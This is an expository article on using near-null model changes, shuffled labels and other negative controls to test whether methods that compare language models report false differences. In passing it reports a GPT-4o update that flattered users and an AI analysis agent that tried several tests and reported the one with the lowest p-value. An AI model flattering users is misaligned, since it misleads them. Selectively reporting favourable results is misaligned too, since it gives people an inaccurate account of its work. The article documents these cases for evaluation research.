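# Near-null interventions as negative controls for methods that compare language models

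## Why comparisons of language models can report differences that are not there

A near-null intervention is a deliberate change to a language model that should leave nearly all of its behaviour the same. Interventions include fine-tuning a model on new data, editing a single fact, and unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Researchers can use near-null interventions to check methods that compare two versions of a model and describe in plain sentences how their behaviour differs. The idea comes from laboratory science, where a negative control is a test condition in which a sound method should find nothing, and a positive control is one with a known difference that it should find. If a comparison method reports many changes after a near-null intervention, some of them may come from the method rather than the model.

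Developers want such comparisons because interventions have side effects that ordinary testing misses. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on the company's evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

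From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors, and notes that the habit did not show up as a sudden drop in an evaluation score. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

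Even a change in instructions can have this effect. In April 2026 Anthropic told the models in Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep their answers short. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for two models, and the company removed the instruction after four days. This was one of several changes that made the tool worse that spring, and Anthropic found the first complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Methods that compare language models also have difficulty telling real differences from normal variation.

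Fixed benchmarks miss such changes because an evaluation detects only what its designers built it to measure (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*). Many tests of behaviour also reduce a response to a single word, such as "Yes" or "No" (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*). Two models can give the same word but justify or hedge it differently. Comparing the models directly avoids the need to guess in advance what might have changed. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of code differ between two versions.

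### From responses to a reported difference

In a typical comparison method, both models respond to the same set of prompts, called the prompt bank. A language model then uses a sample of the responses to generate hypotheses, each a sentence stating a possible difference, such as "Model B gives shorter answers to medical questions". A second language model, the judge, applies each hypothesis to new responses, and the researchers keep the hypotheses that help the judge tell the two models apart. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Pope and colleagues follow this scheme, with a judge that is not told which model wrote which response.

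The oldest of the main families of comparison methods uses language models at every step. In *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o reads small batches of paired responses and names the axes on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. Two other models then score new pairs on each axis.

A second family of methods uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that ranks features by how much more often they occur in one model's outputs than in another's. Related methods look for differences inside the two models.

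More recently, researchers have built agents that write their own prompts. The agents from Google DeepMind's interpretability team can request up to five responses per prompt from each model, over at most ten rounds, before writing a report. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each next word, without using sampled text.

These methods do find real differences. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods they tested found that the newer preview used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's.

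### Sources of spurious separability

Spurious separability is an apparent ability to tell two models apart that comes from the method or from chance rather than from the models' behaviour. An unexpected finding need not be spurious. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Both of their methods missed that assumption but reported shorter and less detailed responses, which were a real side effect of the training.

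Sampling is the first source of chance differences. A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same model gives different responses to the same prompt. Suppose that a model ends half of its responses, at random, with an offer of further help. A researcher sends it the same twenty prompts twice and labels the batches A and B. (Pope and colleagues also typically show twenty paired samples to the model that proposes their hypotheses.) On average each batch contains ten such endings, but a gap of six or more, such as 13 against 7, occurs in about 8% of such trials. A summariser that reads these two batches could well report a difference in personality, writing that Model A is warm and invites follow-up questions while Model B is curt and closes the conversation down, even though A and B are the same model.

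The 8% chance is for a single trait, but responses also vary in length, use of lists, how they open and how much they hedge, and the summariser can pick whichever contrast stands out. With thirty independent traits that each appear half the time, the chance that at least one shows a gap of six or more is 92%. The chance of at least one gap of eight or more, such as 14 against 6, is still 39%. Real traits overlap, which would probably make the true figures somewhat lower, but a summariser can also consider more than thirty traits, which would raise them.

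The summariser's instructions make this worse. Dunlap and colleagues ask GPT-4o to identify the differences between two sets of outputs, and it typically returns five to ten axes for each sample. A model asked for differences will nearly always report some, whether or not the two sets differ. Google DeepMind's team tried to counter this by telling its agent to assume at first that the two models are identical, to distrust small samples, and to report no difference if its hypotheses fail. When the team gave the agent two copies of one model, it still reported false differences, though at a low rate.

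Checking the proposed hypotheses removes many false ones, provided that the check uses new data. In the example, a judge that looks only for a closing offer of help would reach an AUC of 0.65 on the forty responses the hypothesis came from, but its expected AUC on new responses from the same model is 0.5. Testing a hypothesis on the original responses therefore mostly confirms that the summariser read them correctly. Kempf and colleagues report how many hypotheses pass on the original data, but they treat that figure as a consistency check and measure accuracy on 500 separate prompts. Pope and colleagues also keep all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split, because if similar responses to one prompt appear on both sides, the test data are not really new.

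New data do not help much if the method tests many hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of every hundred false hypotheses will pass by chance. VibeCheck's filter has no significance test. It averages the judges' verdicts, scored −1, 0 or +1 for each pair of responses, and discards an axis whose average is below 0.05. With 100 pairs, half of them ties, an axis on which the models do not differ would still reach 0.05 about one time in four. Dunlap and colleagues do report p-values, but for the later step in which the surviving axes predict which model wrote a response. Sparse autoencoders make the problem worse, because each of their features is a candidate difference. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) reviews the common ways of validating features, from reading examples by hand to intervening on the model, and concludes that none of them controls the false discovery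 rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

Differences in test conditions can also be mistaken for differences between the models. If one model responds at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, its text will be more varied and probably contain more errors. The texts then differ, but the intervention did not cause the difference. Using different prompts can have the same effect. Pope and colleagues fault VibeCheck and similar methods for not aligning the prompts on which they compare models. This criticism seems only partly fair to VibeCheck, which compares two responses to the same prompt, although its random batches can mix unrelated topics.

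The judge can also introduce error. Language models that compare two texts sometimes favour the text in one position, so a judge that always sees Model A's response first may report a difference caused only by the order. Dunlap and colleagues run each judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

### The crosscoder artefact

In some methods, the mathematics creates false differences. The best-documented case is the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that Anthropic developed to compare models' internal activity. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of concepts, called latents, for two models at once. Each latent has one activation strength *f*, shared by both models, and a separate vector for each model that gives the latent's contribution to that model's activity. A latent whose vector for the base model has length zero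 plays no part in reconstructing the base model's activity. Researchers took such latents to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. By the length criterion, 3,176 latents belonged to the chat model alone. Three of the researchers recall in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) that most of these latents looked like noise, which prompted a closer look at the training objective. That objective includes an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents small by adding to the loss, for each latent, *f* times the summed lengths of its two vectors. The penalty can go wrong in two ways.

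The researchers call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present in the base model with strength *a*, and the crosscoder gives it a vector of length *b*. In the simplest case the training loss is *f*²(*a* − *b*)² + λ*fb*, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at *b* = *a* − λ/(2*f*), or at *b* = 0 when *a* is smaller than λ/(2*f*). A concept that is merely weaker in the base model can therefore get a base vector of exactly zero, as though it were absent.

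The second is Latent Decoupling. One shared latent with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2*f*. Two separate latents that fire together, one for each model, have the same total penalty, *f* + *f*. The penalty therefore does not favor representing a shared concept with a shared latent.

To see how often this happened, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activity. Most of the 3,176 explained it too well to be specific to the chat model. They also added latents to the base model's activity and measured how far this moved its output towards the chat model's. The half that the length criterion ranked as most chat-specific moved the output no further than the other half. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents and puts no penalty on length. With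 this crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' outputs over the first words of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%.

The false latents looked like a systematic error rather than a result of chance. The vector lengths fell into three distinct groups (base-only, shared and chat-only), and Minder and colleagues found similar effects in crosscoders that other researchers had trained. More data would probably not have helped, because training would still have applied the same penalty.

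Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that false positives may persist even with BatchTopK, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which a model represents a concept, and current methods cannot distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, deliberately accept more false positives. Their version of the crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for features that only one model may use. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where a missed difference is worse than a false alarm. It is less suitable for comparing models that barely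 differ, because training will tend to fill the reserved part of the dictionary whether or not either model has any exclusive features.

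## What a negative control tests

Negative controls began in the laboratory, and epidemiologists later adapted them to questions they cannot settle by experiment. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology with *Negative Controls: A Tool for Detecting Confounding and Bias in Observational Studies* (2010). They describe how a laboratory scientist can leave out an essential ingredient, inactivate it, or check for an effect that the supposed mechanism could not produce.

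Suppose a biologist adds a cell extract to starch, sees the starch break down, and credits amylase, an enzyme in the extract. As a control, she can repeat the experiment without the extract, boil the extract first to destroy the enzyme, or add the extract to cellulose, which amylase cannot digest. These controls detect different errors. If acid in the extract actually breaks down the starch, leaving out the extract also removes the acid, so she does not notice her mistake. Boiling leaves the acid in place, so the starch still breaks down and she learns that the enzyme was not needed.

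Epidemiologists mostly compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Lipsitch and colleagues adapted the laboratory negative control to this problem in two forms. An outcome control keeps the exposure, such as a vaccine, but uses an outcome that the exposure cannot affect. An exposure control keeps the outcome but uses an exposure that cannot cause it.

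Their example of an outcome control concerns influenza vaccination in elderly people. Vaccinated people die less often during the influenza season, but they may also have been healthier to begin with. Outside the season there is hardly any influenza for the vaccine to prevent, so a lower death rate then would suggest that the groups already differed. Injuries can serve the same purpose because an influenza vaccine cannot prevent falls, so a lower injury rate among vaccinated people would also suggest a difference between the groups.

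Schuemie's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter on research with health records, illustrates exposure controls with a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. The researchers also looked at broken arms, concussion and tonsillectomy, which nobody believed to cause the disease. Two of the three had a statistically significant association with it.

A near-null intervention works like an exposure control. Researchers keep the same prompts, judge and statistics, but replace the intervention under study with one that should change very little. An outcome control would be harder to arrange because it needs some part of the model's behaviour that the intervention cannot have affected, and these comparisons are meant to find unexpected side effects.

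### Sharing the error without the effect

A useful control must lack the effect under study but share the sources of error of the real comparison. Schuemie's example of a control that fails the second requirement is the last digit of a person's social security number. It causes no disease, but it is basically random, so it will show no association even in a badly biased study. Comparing a language model with itself at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely word, has the same flaw. The method will find no difference because the two sets of responses should be identical, but the test contains none of the random variation that causes false differences in ordinary use.

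When a control comparison does produce a finding, the argument against the real comparison goes like this:

1. The control lacks the effect under study.
2. Chance would rarely produce a finding this large.
3. So some error in the method or the data produced it.
4. The same error is present in the real comparison.
5. So that error may account for some or all of what the real comparison found.

A lower death rate among vaccinated people after the influenza season would show only that a simple comparison of death rates probably exaggerates how many lives influenza vaccines save. The vaccines could still save lives.

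When the control produces nothing, the argument in favour of the real comparison needs different premises:

1. Every important error in the real comparison also affects the control.
2. The control is sensitive enough to reveal such an error.
3. Nothing in the control cancels the error out.
4. The control revealed nothing.
5. So the real comparison is probably free of important errors, and its findings are probably real.

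A finding on a negative control is evidence of an error in the method only if the control is free of the effect. Some influenza might still circulate after the official end of the season, for example, in which case part of the lower death rate would be a real benefit. Likewise, an intervention that researchers took to be harmless may have changed the model, and the comparison method may have reported the change correctly. This problem has less effect on the argument from a null result. If the method finds nothing on a control that contains a small real effect, the result is no less reassuring about false positives, unless the effect and an error happened to cancel.

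If the control does not share the error with the real comparison, finding nothing in the control is no evidence about that error. A finding in the control also does not prove that the real comparison has the same error, because the error may exist only in the control.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, express the required link as two conditionals. A null result is informative only if an unbiased control implies an unbiased real comparison. A non-null result is informative only if the converse holds, that is, if a biased control implies a biased real comparison. A control can satisfy one condition without the other. If it has all the errors of the real comparison plus one of its own, a null result is informative, but a non-null result could come from the extra error. If it has only some of the real comparison's errors, a non-null result is informative, but a null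 result may mean only that the control lacked the error that matters.

### How controls mislead

Even a control with the right link to the real comparison can mislead. Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that negative controls may lack both specificity and sensitivity. Controls may lack specificity because a non-null result doesn't show what caused it. Researchers who chose a control to detect one kind of bias may be looking at measurement error or missing data. Controls may lack sensitivity because two biases can cancel out and leave an estimate near zero. A null result from a finite sample also never proves that the bias is zero, and a control with too few cases will produce null results whatever the bias.

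More data only partly solves this, since a bias that is small in the control can be large in the real comparison. This seems a particular danger when comparing language models. Suppose a judge mistakes long responses for polite ones. A near-null intervention barely changes the length of responses, so the mistake has little effect on the control. If another intervention makes responses longer, the same judge will rate the model as more polite.

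Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) note in *Negative controls and how to use them* that negative controls are also sometimes poor at revealing errors that hide effects. A judge that guessed at random would pass every negative control, but a positive control would catch it. In health research, Schuemie makes positive controls out of negative ones by adding simulated cases. For example, if a drug does not cause ingrown nails, and simulated cases double the number among patients taking it, a sound method should report a risk ratio of 2.

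The premise of shared error can't be tested, so Bots and colleagues advise researchers to argue for it openly and to specify in advance what they will count as a null result. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias and 43.5% did not specify the type of bias the control was meant to address.

### Calibration with many controls

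Schuemie doubts that anyone could meet the requirement of shared error, even with more care. He thinks the full pattern of errors in real data is unknowable, and that a control with exactly that pattern but no causal effect probably does not exist. He and his colleagues instead use a method called empirical calibration, in which they take many controls, typically 50 to 100, and assume that together these contain the kinds of error that affect the real question.

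Researchers first run the same analysis on every control. Control *i* gives an estimated effect, usually the logarithm of a relative risk, with a standard error τᵢ. The true value is 0. The estimate misses it partly through sampling error, which τᵢ describes, and partly through a bias βᵢ that would remain however large the study was. The method assumes that these biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it estimates μ and σ from the controls. Researchers then judge a new estimate *x*, with standard error τ, by

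*z* = (*x* − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

instead of the usual *x*/τ. The usual formula assumes that μ and σ are both zero.

Suppose the controls give μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, and a new study finds a relative risk of 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.405, with a standard error of 0.15. The usual formula gives *z* = 2.7 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.003. After calibration, *z* is 1.2 and the p-value is 0.11. Collecting more data would shrink the standard error but not σ, so even a very large study that found the same relative risk could not bring the calibrated p-value below about 0.06.

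This calculation needs more than one control, because σ can't be estimated from just one. The best fit to a single control sets μ to that control's estimate and σ to zero, which amounts to assuming that every comparison has the same bias. A single estimate also doesn't show how much of its distance from zero is bias and how much is sampling error. It can reveal a problem with a method, but it gives little idea of how large a false effect the next comparison might produce.

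Calibration works best when the controls share the bias structure of the real comparison. Bots and colleagues report that when the controls do not represent that bias, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones. Calibration therefore weakens the requirement that Schuemie wanted to avoid but does not remove it, since the set of controls as a whole must still contain the error. Bots and colleagues also report that calibration raises the risk of missing real effects.

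Calibrating a method that compares language models would mean running it on dozens of interventions that should change very little. If it typically reported between zero and three differences after these interventions, four differences after a new intervention would not be very surprising, but forty would be. A single near-null intervention gives only one count of differences.

### The dead salmon

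In a well-known negative control from brain research, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2010). They then analysed the scan as they would a human one. fMRI divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal between the task and rest.

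At a threshold of p < 0.001, a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity responded to the photographs, as did a smaller one in its spinal column. According to an earlier poster by Bennett and colleagues (2009), 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about eight false positives on average. False positives also tend to cluster in neighbouring voxels, partly because the analysis smooths the image, and these clusters look like active regions.

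The researchers then repeated the test with two standard corrections, one controlling the false discovery rate and the other the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. With either correction, no voxel was significant, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. Bennett and colleagues concluded that random noise can yield spurious results if researchers do not correct for multiple testing, and that a strict threshold combined with a minimum cluster size, both of which were common, is no substitute. Of 260 relevant articles that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008, 26% did not correct for multiple comparisons.

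People often cite the study as evidence that brain imaging is unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, blame its only figure, which shows the active clusters before correction but not that they disappeared after it. The original data are lost, so they scanned another dead salmon while showing it a flashing checkerboard, and again found clusters before correction and none after.

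The salmon met the first requirement of a negative control about as well as anything could. It shared the scanner noise and the analysis with a human study, but not every source of error. Living people's head movements, breathing and pulse disturb the signal, while the salmon's movement was, in the researchers' words, "exceptionally low". The clean result after correction is therefore good evidence about random noise and multiple testing, but not about errors that arise only in living subjects. The correction also doesn't help researchers who select voxels for their strong response and then measure the response in the same data, which Bennett and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Testing a hypothesis about two language models on the responses that suggested it raises a similar problem.

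### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to methods that explain what happens inside neural networks. Its equivalent of the fish is a network with random weights, which has not learned anything. The paper collects evidence that many methods give plausible explanations even of such networks. Sparse autoencoders, for example, find apparently interpretable features in them. The paper defines a dead salmon narrowly, as a full analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

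In the simplest demonstration, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model from Google. They looked for correlations between its internal activity and whether each sentence was positive or negative, and found some weak ones at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove them, as it did for the salmon.

Other cases survive any such correction. Researchers often study a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the network's internal activity. If the probe does better than guessing, they may conclude that the network has learned to represent the property. But a network with random weights still passes along information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn that the activity produced by "terrible" goes with negative reviews. The probe's success is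 then real and repeatable, and more data would make it more statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to something the network learned.

The paper's remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on *B* randomised copies, then count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by *B* + 1. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

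On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already present in the representations of individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

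A third test, of whether the small open model Pythia-160M represents where places are on the map, gave a more favourable result. The controls were copies of the model that kept its word representations but had randomised layers. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the word representations alone. Passing these through random layers reduced the figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model's advantage over the random copies was far too large to be chance. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

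Methods that compare language models also usually take guessing, an AUC of 0.5, as their baseline. A judge's AUC above 0.5 shows that two sets of responses differ, but not that the intervention under study caused the difference, or that the difference is larger than a trivial change to the model would cause. Random networks cannot serve as the control because they produce gibberish, and a judge reading gibberish makes few of the errors it makes on fluent text. The control therefore has to be a working model that has barely changed.

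## Exact nulls and near-nulls

An exact null is a comparison in which the true difference between the models is zero by construction, so any difference a method reports is false. A near-null intervention changes the model slightly. Researchers expect the true difference to be small but do not know that it is zero, so they cannot be sure that a reported difference is false.

Exact nulls are easier to interpret than near-nulls, but they are less like a real comparison. The table lists four possible controls, starting with the one that gives the most certainty.

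| Control | True difference | What it can show that the others cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle the labels on real responses | Zero | How often chance produces a finding in the very responses under study |
| Sample twice from the same weights | Zero, if the model has not changed between runs | Errors from collecting the two sets of responses differently |
| Change the numerical precision of the weights | Usually very small | Findings that rest on slight differences with no subject |
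| Make a narrow intervention | Small, as far as anyone knows | Errors that arise only when training has really changed something |

### Shuffled labels

Suppose a researcher has 200 responses from a base model and 200 from an intervention model. She pools them and splits them at random into two groups of 200, labeled A and B. The responses are unchanged, but their labels no longer depend on which model wrote them.

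A shuffle tests different parts of a method depending on when it is done. If a researcher shuffles only the scores a judge has already assigned, she tests the last statistical step, and she can repeat the shuffle thousands of times with very little compute. If she shuffles before a language model proposes hypotheses, she tests the whole method, including the summariser's tendency to produce a contrast whenever it is prompted for one. Each shuffle then needs a full run, which is affordable for some methods. Pope and colleagues paid about 9 cents to propose and check each hypothesis, so a hundred shuffled runs with 135 hypotheses each would cost roughly $1,200.

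*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) tests a method for ranking language models on data with shuffled model labels. The data come from 15 open models on up to four multiple-choice benchmarks, and the labels are shuffled within each question to preserve its difficulty. The method should produce a false winner anywhere on a benchmark at most 5% of the time. Over 200 shuffles per benchmark, the rate was 5.0% to 7.0%, with a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, which is consistent with 5%.

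Researchers can also shuffle the candidate findings instead of the comparison. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) look for the kinds of question on which a single model makes more errors. For each of a list of yes/no properties, such as whether the input is long, they calculate how much the error rate differs between questions with and without the property. They then make decoys by picking a property at random and shuffling its yes/no values across the questions. A decoy can't explain the errors, so the size of its difference shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

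With *L* real properties and *K* decoys, they estimate the share of false findings at a threshold τ as

(*L*/*K*) × *D*(τ) / *R*(τ)

where *D*(τ) is the number of decoys, and *R*(τ) the number of real properties, with a difference of at least τ. They use the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out questions.

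To measure how often this goes wrong, they shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, which removed any real connection between the errors and the properties. The test used 41 properties and 100 decoys on questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents. The procedure selected at least one property in 23.0% of the shuffles, and at least one survived the held-out check in 8.5%. With a standard correction for multiple tests, the corresponding rates were 4.6% and 1.4%.

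The high rate of false selections comes mostly from having too few decoys. When no property matters, the 41 properties and 100 decoys are like 141 draws from the same distribution, and the largest is a real property about 29% of the time (41/141). When that happens, no decoy has as large a difference, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property passes. The measured rate is somewhat lower than 29%, probably because the properties overlap. In a separate set of shuffles, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the rate from 22.6% to 9.8%.

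Repantis and colleagues also planted a real effect in simulated data. With samples as small as theirs, the procedure found it 80% of the time only when the error rates differed by 36 to 37 percentage points, or 46 to 47 points in the LongBench set-up. With a 15-point difference, it found the effect in fewer than 10% of simulations. Their audits of two public benchmarks confirmed no properties, and they rightly decline to conclude that the errors had no pattern. A procedure this insensitive could also miss moderate side effects of a near-null intervention.

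### Shuffled data for an AI analyst

The same idea works when a language model does the analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent a dataset and a yes/no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For the control, they shuffled every column independently. This keeps each column's values but removes all relationships between columns, so the agent should not find any.

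They ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data, for each of 11 datasets. They also varied details that should not matter, for example by adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names, or telling the agent that the answer was surely yes. They then applied two checks. One asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The other uses the overlap coefficient,

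OVL = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

where *f* is the distribution of answers on the real data and *g* the distribution on shuffled data. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are the same and 0 if they do not overlap at all. The researchers required a value below 0.2. For two bell curves of equal width, that means averages about 2.6 standard deviations apart.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on student–teacher ratios in schools, failed only the comparison with shuffled data. The agent's average answer was 55.8, significantly above 50, but the overlap with its answers on shuffled data was 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed because its overlap was only 0.10. Someone who looked only at the averages would have trusted the school result more than the mortgage result. A single run was even less reliable,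 since all 11 datasets produced a yes in at least some runs.

The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship in shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues read these analyses and found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. A language model that proposes differences between two other models could make the same mistakes, and shuffling the labels before it reads the responses would reveal them.

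The comparison of two distributions also applies here. A researcher could run a comparison method many times on the real pair of models and many times on shuffled responses, then check how much the two distributions of the number of reported differences overlap. This is more informative than a single shuffled run, which may report no differences by chance.

### Two samples from the same weights

Shuffling the model labels cannot reveal a fault in how researchers collected the responses. If one model ran at a higher temperature, shuffling spreads its more erratic responses across both groups and removes the difference between them. Running the same model twice, once in each role with that role's settings, preserves the fault. If the method then reports a difference, the cause must be chance or some part of the set-up, such as the temperature.

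Li and Ni, for example, compared each model with itself, so any winner was false. They asked every question in 16 formats, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options, and used eight formats for one side of the comparison and the other eight for the other side. A simple method that averaged results from prompts with and without solved examples produced a false winner in 18.7% of these comparisons. Li and Ni's own method, which produces a winner only if the results from both kinds of prompt agree, did so in 3.6%.

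The simple method had looked sound in an easier test, where it produced a false winner only 4.3% of the time on simulated benchmarks with equally good models. But the simulation had no differences in wording between the two sides, so it could not show their effect. More questions would not have helped either, because a wording that makes every question a little easier has the same effect however many questions there are.

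Two samples collected under one model name are an exact null only if the same model produced both. Li and Ni point out that a company can change the model behind a name while an experiment is running. A researcher who works with open weights can rule this out, but one who sends prompts to a commercial service often cannot.

Google DeepMind's team found a low rate of false reports when its agent compared a model with itself, but the test was fairly small. The team starts the agent from 50 different opening prompts for each pair of models. When the models were different releases of Gemini, the agent reported a difference in nearly all 50 runs. With identical models, the true rate of false reports could be as high as about 6% even if none occurred in 50 runs.

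The agent's instructions also set a 5% significance level, but no statistical test enforces it. The agent chooses its prompts as it goes, and it both proposes and confirms a difference in the same run. The team expects that giving these two jobs to separate agents would substantially reduce false reports.

### A known difference inside an exact null

The same team wanted a test in which the models differ in exactly one known way. Giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as never to use the letter "e" when the question is about maths, may not achieve this. The model processes its instructions before every response, so an instruction about maths may slightly change how it answers a question about cooking. The agent might report that change, and the researchers would wrongly count a true finding as false.

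They therefore add the instruction only when another language model confirms that the prompt meets the condition. For every other prompt, both copies receive the same text and have the same weights, so the comparison is an exact null. When the condition is met, the instruction can cause differences beyond the intended one. An order to avoid the letter "e" will also change the vocabulary and probably the length of a response, and these are real differences too.

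In one of these tests, the hidden instruction was to use British spelling whenever the prompt contained a spelling mistake. The agent missed this and instead reported that one copy of the model called itself Gemini when asked "Are you Gemini?", while the other described itself only as a language model trained by Google. That question has no spelling mistake, so neither copy should have received the instruction. The difference was probably due to chance, unless the model that checked prompts for spelling mistakes made an error.

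For subtler behaviours, the team lets the model respond normally and then asks it to rewrite the response with one change, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four. This makes other differences even smaller. Fine-tuning a model to have one odd behaviour gives less control, because the training usually changes other things too.

### Small changes to the weights

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. This involves no new training and does not favour any subject, but it slightly shifts the probabilities of words. If a comparison method reports that the rounded model has become more conservative or more likely to discuss music, the report is probably false or based on a difference too small to matter. Severe rounding can make a model noticeably worse, so this control is a near-null rather than an exact null.

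Rounding is also useful at temperature zero, where comparing a model with itself tests nothing. Rounding can shift the probabilities enough to change one word, and everything after that word may then be different. Researchers want to keep this source of difference out of ordinary comparisons, so Pope and colleagues rounded both models in each of their case studies to 8 bits in the same way.

A narrow intervention, such as unlearning one series of novels, is the least certain of the four controls but the closest to a real comparison. It involves actual training and any side effects. Some errors appear only under these conditions. For example, the crosscoder error called Complete Shrinkage makes a concept that is weaker in one model look absent from it. A narrow intervention might trigger this error because it can weaken some concepts slightly. Comparing identical models would not, because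 every concept is equally strong in both.

Rewolinski and colleagues' study of AI analysts included a near-null of known size, made by building an artificial outcome rather than shuffling the columns. The real predictors explained 1% of the variance in this outcome, and random noise explained the other 99%. The agent's average answer was still yes on the mortgage data and on a dataset about red cards in football, so both datasets, which had passed the two original checks, failed this one.

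The agent's yes was correct here, though it would have been false on shuffled columns. A relationship existed, and with enough data even one that explains 1% of the variance is statistically significant. The standard changed from whether there is any relationship to whether there is one worth acting on, which is what a school needs to know when deciding whether to hire more teachers, to take the researchers' example.

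### Why large samples reject every near-null

The ordinary test of a hypothesis about two models is whether the judge's AUC is above exactly 0.5. If the models are identical, this test gives a false positive about 5% of the time at the usual threshold, however many responses the judge reads, but if they differ slightly, the result depends on the number of responses.

If the judge scores *N* responses, half from each model, chance moves the AUC by about 1/√(3*N*) around 0.5. This standard error shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. The true gap Δ = AUC − 0.5 does not shrink, so the ratio between them, Δ√(3*N*), grows without limit and eventually passes any threshold. Pope and colleagues give a formula for the number of judgments needed:

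*N* ≈ (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² / (3Δ²)

Here α is the permitted rate of false positives, 1 − β is the desired chance of detecting the gap, and each *z* is the corresponding standard normal quantile. For a single test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842. An AUC of 0.55 then requires about 820 judgments, an AUC of 0.51 about 20,600, and an AUC of 0.501 about 2.1 million.

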